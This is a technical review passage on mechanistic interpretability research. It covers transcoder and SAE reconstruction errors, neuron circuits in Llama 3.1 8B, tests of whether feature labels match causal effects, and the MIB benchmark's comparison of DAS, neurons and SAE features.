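An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so if the transcoder misses a step, the graph can show that an unidentified step affected the answer but not what produced that step. These gaps accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% of the influence passes through features at both. For one example prompt in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.80 on a measure that gives credit for partly explained inputs, but 0.61 on one that favors complete explanations. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

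Marks and colleagues' circuits for subject–verb agreement depend on the residual stream's SAE errors. Informal experiments in Gemma-2-2B tested what these errors contribute, using sentences that contain a relative clause and for which the model clearly preferred the right verb. Replacing the errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Then restoring about 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

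Restoring features that later SAEs capture can thus repair much of the damage. This suggests that the errors contain information from which the model computes those features. The errors might hold partial results that several layers build up together, or ordinary features that the earlier SAEs failed to learn. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The original hypothesis, that the errors help to compute a single "plural subject" feature, proved too simple. Restoring features could also compensate for damage to a separate route that runs only through the errors.

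The location of the errors also matters. Removing them from a few neighbouring early layers did little harm, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. So the errors are more than harmless noise on this task, although nobody has shown what they compute. The experiments used SAEs in Gemma, so the errors in Haiku's transcoder may matter more or less.

### Tracing circuits in ordinary neurons

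Ordinary neurons leave no reconstruction error because they are already part of the model. Researchers had mostly avoided them because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large and too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues used the agreement task and Llama 3.1 8B to challenge the belief about size.

Using the MLPs' hidden units instead of their outputs made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so individual units matter. The outputs have no similar property that would tie a variable to a single coordinate.

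With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP and also halving the gradients where Llama's hidden units multiply two numbers together. Without the halving, the product would be counted twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 each time, a total of 12 for an output of 6. With halved gradients, each number is credited with 3, which adds up to the correct total.

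The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons, and evaluated each circuit in the original model on 40 new sentence pairs per sentence type. The circuit of about 200 neurons was faithful and also nearly complete, meaning the model could hardly do the task without it. The SAE circuits in the comparison could count an entire error vector as one node, which if anything favoured the SAEs.

### The capital question in Llama

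Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions like the Dallas one and traced circuits in the chat version of the same model. For each question, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, except for 12 they excluded by hand. The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku.

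Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states.

One "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Haiku made the same mistake when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "capital" features. The agreement is good evidence for a separate state-to-capital step, because the two studies used different models and different units of analysis.

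The evidence for the Texas variable is weaker in Llama than in Haiku. Multiplying a neuron's activation can strengthen, remove or reverse its effect, but it doesn't test whether California's neurons would produce "Sacramento". The neuron labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so this group may already represent something close to the state. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

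### Whether a learned dictionary is necessary

These results show that neuron circuits need not be far larger than circuits built from learned dictionaries, which removes one argument for using dictionaries. Researchers can find a small set of MLP neurons that controls a behaviour without training a dictionary, and they can apply the same method at any stage of a model's training.

The components are harder to understand. The 23 labelled neurons make up only 9% of the Dallas circuit, and neurons needed meaningful descriptions to be selected. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In their agreement experiments, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness needed about 100,000 connections.

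Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored much better than neurons on automatic measures of interpretability, even when they counted only strongly active neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison didn't include neurons chosen by gradient-based tracing. That is a fair criticism of the circuit comparison, but better tracing doesn't make a neuron that responds to several unrelated things easier to label. A dictionary may therefore still help researchers form a hypothesis, such as that the middle step is "Texas", which they can then test on neurons without the unexplained error that a dictionary leaves.

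## Whether a feature's label matches its causal effect

A label such as "Texas", based on the texts on which a feature is most active, is a hypothesis about what the feature does. Researchers often check it by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on new texts. This test doesn't change the model, so even a perfect score shows only that the feature and the property the label describes occur together.

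### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims to interpretability. Claims on each rung need stronger evidence than those on the rung below.

| Rung | Question about a feature labelled "Texas" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is it active on texts about Texas? | Run the model on many texts |
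| Intervention | Does deleting it change the model's answers, on average? | Edit the feature on many prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular answer have been different without it? | Edit the feature on this prompt, and specify what else stays the same |

A feature's label describes an association, which depends on the texts the researchers compared. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, researchers could mistake a feature for formality for one for honesty. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues estimated that about half used words, such as "encodes", that readers could take to claim more than the method supports. The estimate is rough because language models did most of the classification.

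Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim requires inferring everything that determined the actual run, changing the feature, and recomputing the output with everything else the same, and that ordinary patching only changes the feature. This requirement seems too strict for questions about activations. A language model's logits depend only on its weights and the prompt, so rerunning the prompt without the feature shows what the logits would have been. Questions about concepts are harder, such as whether the model would have answered "Austin" if it hadn't known that Dallas is in Texas. The feature's label doesn't specify which change in the activations would count as not knowing this, or whether later layers should be allowed to respond to the change.

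### A toy model with known features

A feature's direction can also look right even though the feature fails to activate when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model that compresses 32 input quantities, the true features, into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The model drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22 along directions that can be read from its weights.

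Bal trained two top-K SAEs on the model's activations, each with 128 features. The good one keeps 4 features active at a time, and the deliberately poor one keeps 13. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign, and counted the true feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

Bal then deleted the matched SAE feature on inputs where only the true feature was present. The ablation's specificity is the drop in the true feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. If the true feature's output falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 160. Bal also ran a steering test, turning the SAE feature on where the true feature was absent, and later repeated the experiment with stricter control of numerical randomness.

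| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matches that were never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| First run: median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Rerun: true features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Rerun: recovered, but match never active | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Rerun: median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |

The 22 pairs include matches below the recovery threshold, although Bal's abstract presents the 17 of 22, or 77%, as a share of the features that passed it. Bal names only one of the 17 that passed it. The 9% and 17% from the rerun are true shares of recovered features. These rates all come from one small artificial model, so they don't indicate how common the problem is in language models.

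The inactive matches in the rerun all occur because the toy model stores some pairs of true features in opposite directions and the comparison ignores sign. For example, the directions of features 1 and 8 have a cosine similarity of −0.9998. If feature 1 has unit direction $w$, an input with only feature 1 at strength 0.6 gives the activation $0.6w$, and an input with only feature 8 at that strength gives about $-0.6w$. An SAE feature that reads along $w$ has a strength of 0.6 on the first input and zero on the second, because ReLU turns the negative value into zero. The comparison still counts it as a near-perfect match for both true features.

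Deleting the SAE feature can't affect feature 8, since its strength is already zero there. Forcing it to a negative strength raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. All five inactive matches in the rerun could steer their true features in this way. However, an SAE feature never has a negative strength in an ordinary run, so these results don't show that the matches normally have this effect. A comparison that took sign into account would have rejected all five without any intervention. The rerun is therefore better evidence against ignoring sign than against geometric matching in general. Bal attributes most of the first run's failures instead to the matched feature repeatedly failing to rank among the 13 strongest.

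Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts, using estimated directions and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched features was never active when its concept was present. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. One feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so naming it after any one of them would be misleading.

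### Features for a single token

Labels are much easier to verify for single-token features, which are active on one word and its close variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families, and tested whether deleting a single-token feature lowers the logit of its token.

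The tests used features whose direction points clearly toward one token's embedding. Each test deleted a feature wherever it was active and compared the damage with that from deleting random features of similar strength. Apart from a test on one layer of GPT-2 Small, the experiments covered seven combinations of model and SAE. Deleting the selected features did significantly more damage than deleting the random ones in 178 of 208 layers.

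| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
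| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

Most of the median effects are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of one percent, while a change of −0.3744 lowers them by 31%. The averages are larger because some features have much larger effects than others. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Across models, deleting a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features and 13% of ordinary-noun features.

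"Necessary" therefore means only that the feature detectably changes the score for the token as the next word, at positions where the feature is active. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs its "Manhattan" feature to answer a question about New York.

The selection method may also contribute to the result, since removing a vector that points toward a token could lower that token's logit whatever the feature represents. To check this, Cho and colleagues used other features with the most similar alignment as controls in nine layers. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more in eight of them, but few controls were closely matched. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing even these controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so alignment may explain a good part of the effect there.

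Features with similar labels can also have very different effects in the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK SAE have a feature for the token "al", as in "et al." Deleting the Gemma Scope feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38, and deleting the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. Anyone who switches SAEs therefore has to repeat the intervention, even if the new feature's label looks the same.

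### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often find features by ranking them by how closely their activity follows some behaviour, and then steer or delete the top ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. An intervention may move activations in a direction in which they never vary across natural prompts. Two networks could then agree on every natural prompt but respond differently to the intervention.

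To measure the gap, they compare two predictions. The first, $\rho$, fits a straight line to the feature's activity and the model's output across prompts, and multiplies the slope by the average edit. The second, $\alpha$, is the gradient-based estimate from attribution patching, averaged over prompts. The difference has exactly three parts:

$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e .$$

Here $s$ is the difference between the trend across prompts and the model's local sensitivity. The term $c$ comes from quantities that vary with the feature but that the edit doesn't change, or from parts of the edit that the fitted line doesn't cover. The term $e$ arises when the model is more sensitive on the prompts where the edit is larger. Each of the paper's small examples isolates one of these terms.

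| Source of the gap | Example | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $x$ is −1 or 1, the output is $x^3$, and the edit adds 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 |
| $c$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the output is $x_2$, and the edit adds 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $e$ | $x$ is 0 or 2, the output is $x^2/4$, and the edit sets $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last example, the edit changes the output by −1 when $x$ is 2 and has no effect when $x$ is 0. The average change is −0.5, so the prediction from association is right and the prediction from the gradient is wrong. The decomposition explains why two predictions differ, but only real interventions can show which is more accurate.

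Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks. When deleting a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the prediction from association. Part of this difference arose because the fitted line used only the last token position. It therefore predicted no change for features that were never active there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Averaging over positions removed most of this problem, but the line's predicted changes were still typically several times larger than the gradient estimates.

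Guo and colleagues' main example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A discovery method based on feature importance had selected 39 features for this task. Deleting the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much, so that feature normally makes the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this task after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better, so it illustrates that a high-scoring feature can have little effect, but not how often this happens.

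### When deleting a feature changes nothing

The top-ranked feature in the Turkish example may still matter if other features took over its role when it was removed. In the IOI circuit, backup heads can make a head look less important than it is in the same way. Measuring a gradient instead doesn't rule this out, because when either of two features is enough on its own, a small change to one may also have no effect.

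If the feature was never active on the prompts, as with Bal's inactive matches, deleting it tested nothing. If it was active, the unchanged output still has several possible explanations. In the table, A is the deleted feature and B is another feature. In every row, the output is normally 1 and stays at 1 when A is deleted.

| Relation between A and B | Delete B | Delete both | Turn A on where both are off | Delete A, hold B at its normal value |
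|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant: output = B | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 |
| Both are active and either is enough: output = min(A + B, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| B becomes active only if A is deleted: output = A + B | 1 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| B copies A and cancels it: output = 1 + A − B | 2 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

Researchers can detect redundancy by comparing the effect of deleting both features, called joint ablation, with the effect of deleting B alone. In the first row the output falls to 0 either way, so A adds nothing. In the second and third rows it falls only when both features are deleted.

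Activating A where both features are normally off shows whether A can produce the effect by itself. It doesn't show whether A does so in ordinary runs, as Bal's steering results illustrate. The test is more convincing if it activates A at a strength that A reaches naturally.

Joshi and colleagues note that a claim that a feature is necessary has to specify what stays fixed. A path-specific intervention, such as path patching, deletes feature A but holds feature B at its normal value. This exposes a backup that would otherwise take over, or a second route that cancels the effect of the first. It doesn't reveal A's contribution when both features are already active and either is enough to produce the behavior, because B still produces it after A is deleted.

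Cho and colleagues call the Llama Scope features locally redundant, but they didn't test this by deleting several features together. They deleted each feature separately, applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at that layer, and checked the token's rank. The rank number at most doubled for 96–98% of the features, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope in the two Gemma-2 models. But the same was true of at least 99.96% of unrelated control features, because deleting them changed almost nothing. A stable rank is therefore consistent with a feature being either irrelevant or redundant. Deleting the Llama-3.1-8B features also had the largest median effect on the final logit, which doesn't suggest that other features fully replaced them.

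Guo and colleagues deleted sets of up to ten features, but they chose one kind of set by summing gradient estimates for single features and the others by discovery scores. Two features that can each replace the other may both have estimates near zero, so the gradient method would tend to leave them out. The interventions also kept the SAE error in place. That error may contain the same information as a deleted feature, so a search for what compensates for the deletion should include the error as well as the other features.

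## Comparing neurons, sparse features and learned subspaces on one benchmark

Researchers can look for a variable in a model's neurons, in SAE features or in a subspace learned for that variable, but they have mostly tested these options on different tasks. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly to compare these options. It has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits, and the other, the causal variable track, scores methods for locating a given variable in a model.

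### Featurizers

Each method on MIB's causal variable track provides a featurizer and its inverse, which work like the alignment maps Sutter and colleagues tested on random networks. The featurizer rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns the variable to some of them. MIB then swaps the values of those coordinates between runs. The score is the IIA on every task except IOI.

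| Method | New coordinates | How the researchers choose among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | none, the activation stays as it is | take all of them |
| Neurons | none, the activation stays as it is | learned mask |
| Principal components | directions along which activations vary most | learned mask |
| SAE | feature strengths, plus the SAE error | learned mask |
| DAS | a rotation learned for this variable | take the first $k$ |

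"Neurons" here are the individual coordinates of an activation, usually in the residual stream. A mask gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source input. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to make the model's answers after a swap match the causal model's predictions as often as possible.

An SAE's features recover the original activation exactly only when the SAE's reconstruction error is added, so MIB adds the base input's error back after every swap. Suppose a direction encodes a variable with the value 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and the SAE reconstructs 80% of each value. Swapping the features gives 4 from the source and leaves 0.2 from the base's error, so the patched value is 4.2, whereas swapping the direction itself would give 5.

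### Tasks and variables

| Task | Hypothesised variables | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour | position of the right option (the answer pointer), and its letter | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| ARC (Easy), school science questions | same | Gemma, Llama |
| RAVEL, facts about cities | country, continent, language | Gemma, Llama |
| Two-digit addition | the carried 1 | Gemma, Llama |
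| IOI | the repeated name, and its position | GPT-2 Small |

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option (the pointer) and then looks up that option's letter. The source question differs from the base question in both the order of the options and their letters, so that the two variables can be tested separately. For example, the right answer might be the fourth option, D, in the base question and the third option, F, in the source question. Swapping in the source's pointer should then make the model answer C, the letter of the base question's third option, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer F.

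In RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another one. If the swap changes Paris's country to Japan, the model should name Japan as the country but still say that Paris is in Europe. Replacing the whole vector can't meet both requirements because it changes every attribute at once.

### The scores

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

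| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: pointer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC: pointer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
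| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average for every variable in every model except the carry in Gemma, where all the methods did badly. SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 combinations of variable and model where both were tested.

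The best-layer scores for the letter are not very informative. The model's prediction depends only on the vector at the last token after the last layer, so patching that whole vector must transfer the source's answer. The averages across layers are more informative, but they can't realistically be expected to reach 100%, since a model may not hold a variable in every layer.

The good results for neurons also don't show that single coordinates have clear meanings. Training didn't penalize masks for selecting many coordinates, so a mask could work by moving a large part of the activation. DAS had a similar advantage with the letter, where Mueller and colleagues let it use half the dimensions of the residual stream, but for the pointer it used only 16 dimensions.

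On IOI, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position and token signals in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They refitted Wang and colleagues' equation on their own sentences, which gave

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 0.048+2.005\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.768\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

The score is the mean squared error between this prediction and the model's logit difference after a swap, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best assignment to whole heads. The benchmark did not test SAEs on this task. The position result is much stronger evidence than the token result. A patch that did nothing would miss the prediction by 4.01 (a squared error of about 16) when a swap should invert the position signal, but by only 1.54 (about 2.4 squared) when it should invert the token signal.

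### Is the comparison fair to sparse autoencoders?

Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS came first, because it is the only method that uses the causal model's predictions to construct its features. They treat its scores as an upper reference point for methods that construct features without supervision. SAE training doesn't use the causal model's predictions, so an SAE can score lower than DAS without having failed at its own objective. MIB also doesn't measure whether a method can suggest a variable that nobody had thought of, as SAEs did with the word "and" in the IOI circuit.

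The comparison with neurons is fairer, because the researchers trained the masks over neurons and over SAE features on the same predictions. The SAEs still have two disadvantages. Part of the variable may remain in the base's SAE error, as in the example above, and a mask over a large dictionary has many more entries to learn. The second problem should be worst for the colour questions, which have only 110 training examples. But on RAVEL, with about 30,000 training pairs, SAE features still averaged 1 to 4 points below neurons. The results therefore support only the conclusion that these public SAEs did not make known variables easier to isolate.

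Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result for steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features and tried to make two Gemma-2 models write about each concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text.

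| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature made detection far better but steering slightly worse, which is another case where a feature's label doesn't fully match its effect.

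Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatically generated labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* supports this explanation, because it reports better steering results from features matched to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering still did worse than prompting. Prompting also did better with these tags than with the original labels, so some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts.

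### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. Most were for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several search methods helped with this, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

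Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the rotated activation through a small MLP during training, and the second applies only tanh, a simple nonlinear function. Each cell below is the IIA averaged over Llama's layers.

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL: continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL: country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
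| RAVEL: language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Colour questions: pointer | 77 | not submitted | 81 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 53 | not submitted |

The gains on RAVEL are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear featurizer can find variables the model doesn't have, citing Sutter and colleagues' work on random networks. They ask for more evidence that the model uses what these methods find. The simpler version did as well as the MLP on RAVEL, so the gains there didn't require the more flexible method. The MLP also isn't used after training, which should make it harder for the method to memorise answers, although it could still lead the search to a misleading subspace. Training the same featurizers on a randomly initialised Llama would directly test whether they find variables the model doesn't have.

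### The carried 1 in addition

The nonlinear method with tanh did not improve on DAS for the carry, and it is doubtful that there was a carry variable to find. To compute 27 + 35, the causal model first adds the ones digits, 7 + 5 = 12, which gives a last digit of 2 and a carry of 1. It then adds the tens digits and the carry, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which gives 62. Setting the carry to 0 should change the answer to 52.

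A source sum isolates the carry if it keeps the tens digits and changes the ones digits so that they no longer add up to 10 or more, as in 21 + 34. A subspace that holds the answer's tens digit would also pass this test, but random source sums can distinguish it from one that holds the carry.

| Source sum | Its carry | Answer to 27 + 35 if the patch moves the carry | Answer if the patch moves the tens digit of the source's answer |
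|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 = 55 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| 41 + 32 = 73 | 0 | 52 | 72 |
| 48 + 36 = 84 | 1 | 62 | 82 |

MIB uses equal numbers of isolating and random source sums. A patch that does nothing fails on every isolating pair but succeeds on the roughly half of random pairs whose base and source have the same carry, so it should score around 25%. Gemma's averages were between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama encodes each of these numbers as one token, which may explain why Llama did better.

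Llama's more promising score with DAS, 54%, is an average over two kinds of source sum. At the last token in Llama's middle layers, DAS seemed to find the carry when the source sums were isolating ones, but it failed completely on random sums. Mueller and colleagues conclude that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer. A subspace that held only that digit would be right on all the isolating pairs and few of the random ones, so its average would be slightly above 50%, close to the measured score.

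They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues found an apparent carry variable in the same Llama model, but the model could add almost as well without it, which favours the first explanation.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for a different method of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. They propose that it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. Llama also represents the months in a circle, so it could instead have found the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

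The first experiment used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting point, the offset and the result. Suppose the base question asks which month is two months after April (June), and the source question asks which month is six months after October (April). The table shows the answer that swapping each variable should produce in this example, and the IIA on held-out pairs.

| Swapped variable | Predicted answer | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Plain addition |
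|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | December | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Offset | October | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Result | April | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The researchers swapped the starting point and offset just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result just after it. The subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the residual stream. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. The lower scores for the inputs in plain addition may mean that Llama has already begun to merge the two numbers before this MLP.

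These results don't show whether the result variable is "April" or 16, since swapping either would produce the same month. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues patched the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. If the variable were "February", the model should give that month or perhaps 2, but if it were the sum, the model should answer 14. In more than 60% of these patches, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (such as 114), and it never gave a month. They also patched the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months, and Llama answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

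This also helps explain Llama's mistakes. It answers only 65% of the questions about months correctly when the offset goes up to 24. But when the researchers patched from questions it had got wrong, the addition prompt produced the right sum 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The evidence for weekdays is weaker, despite their high IIA. The researchers had to number Monday as 5 to make the patches between weekdays and addition fit, and in another experiment they got the best results by numbering Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

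To find out how the MLP adds, the researchers looked for neurons that write mainly into the subspace DAS had found for the result. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. Unlike the DAS swaps, the ablation provides evidence that the model depends on these neurons when it answers normally.

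The neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group represents the sum as an angle on a circle. With a period of 10, for example, 27 and 35 correspond to 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn. These add up to 1.2 turns, which ends at the same point as 0.2, so the last digit is 2. With a period of 100, the two numbers add up to 0.62 of a turn, which places the sum near 62. Neither calculation needs a carry from the other.

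If Llama adds this way, it may have no carry for DAS to find, and MIB's poor scores on that variable would reflect its absence rather than a failure of the methods. But Feucht and colleagues did not test for a carry, and they suspect that their set of 28 neurons leaves out some with long periods, which matter most when both numbers are large.
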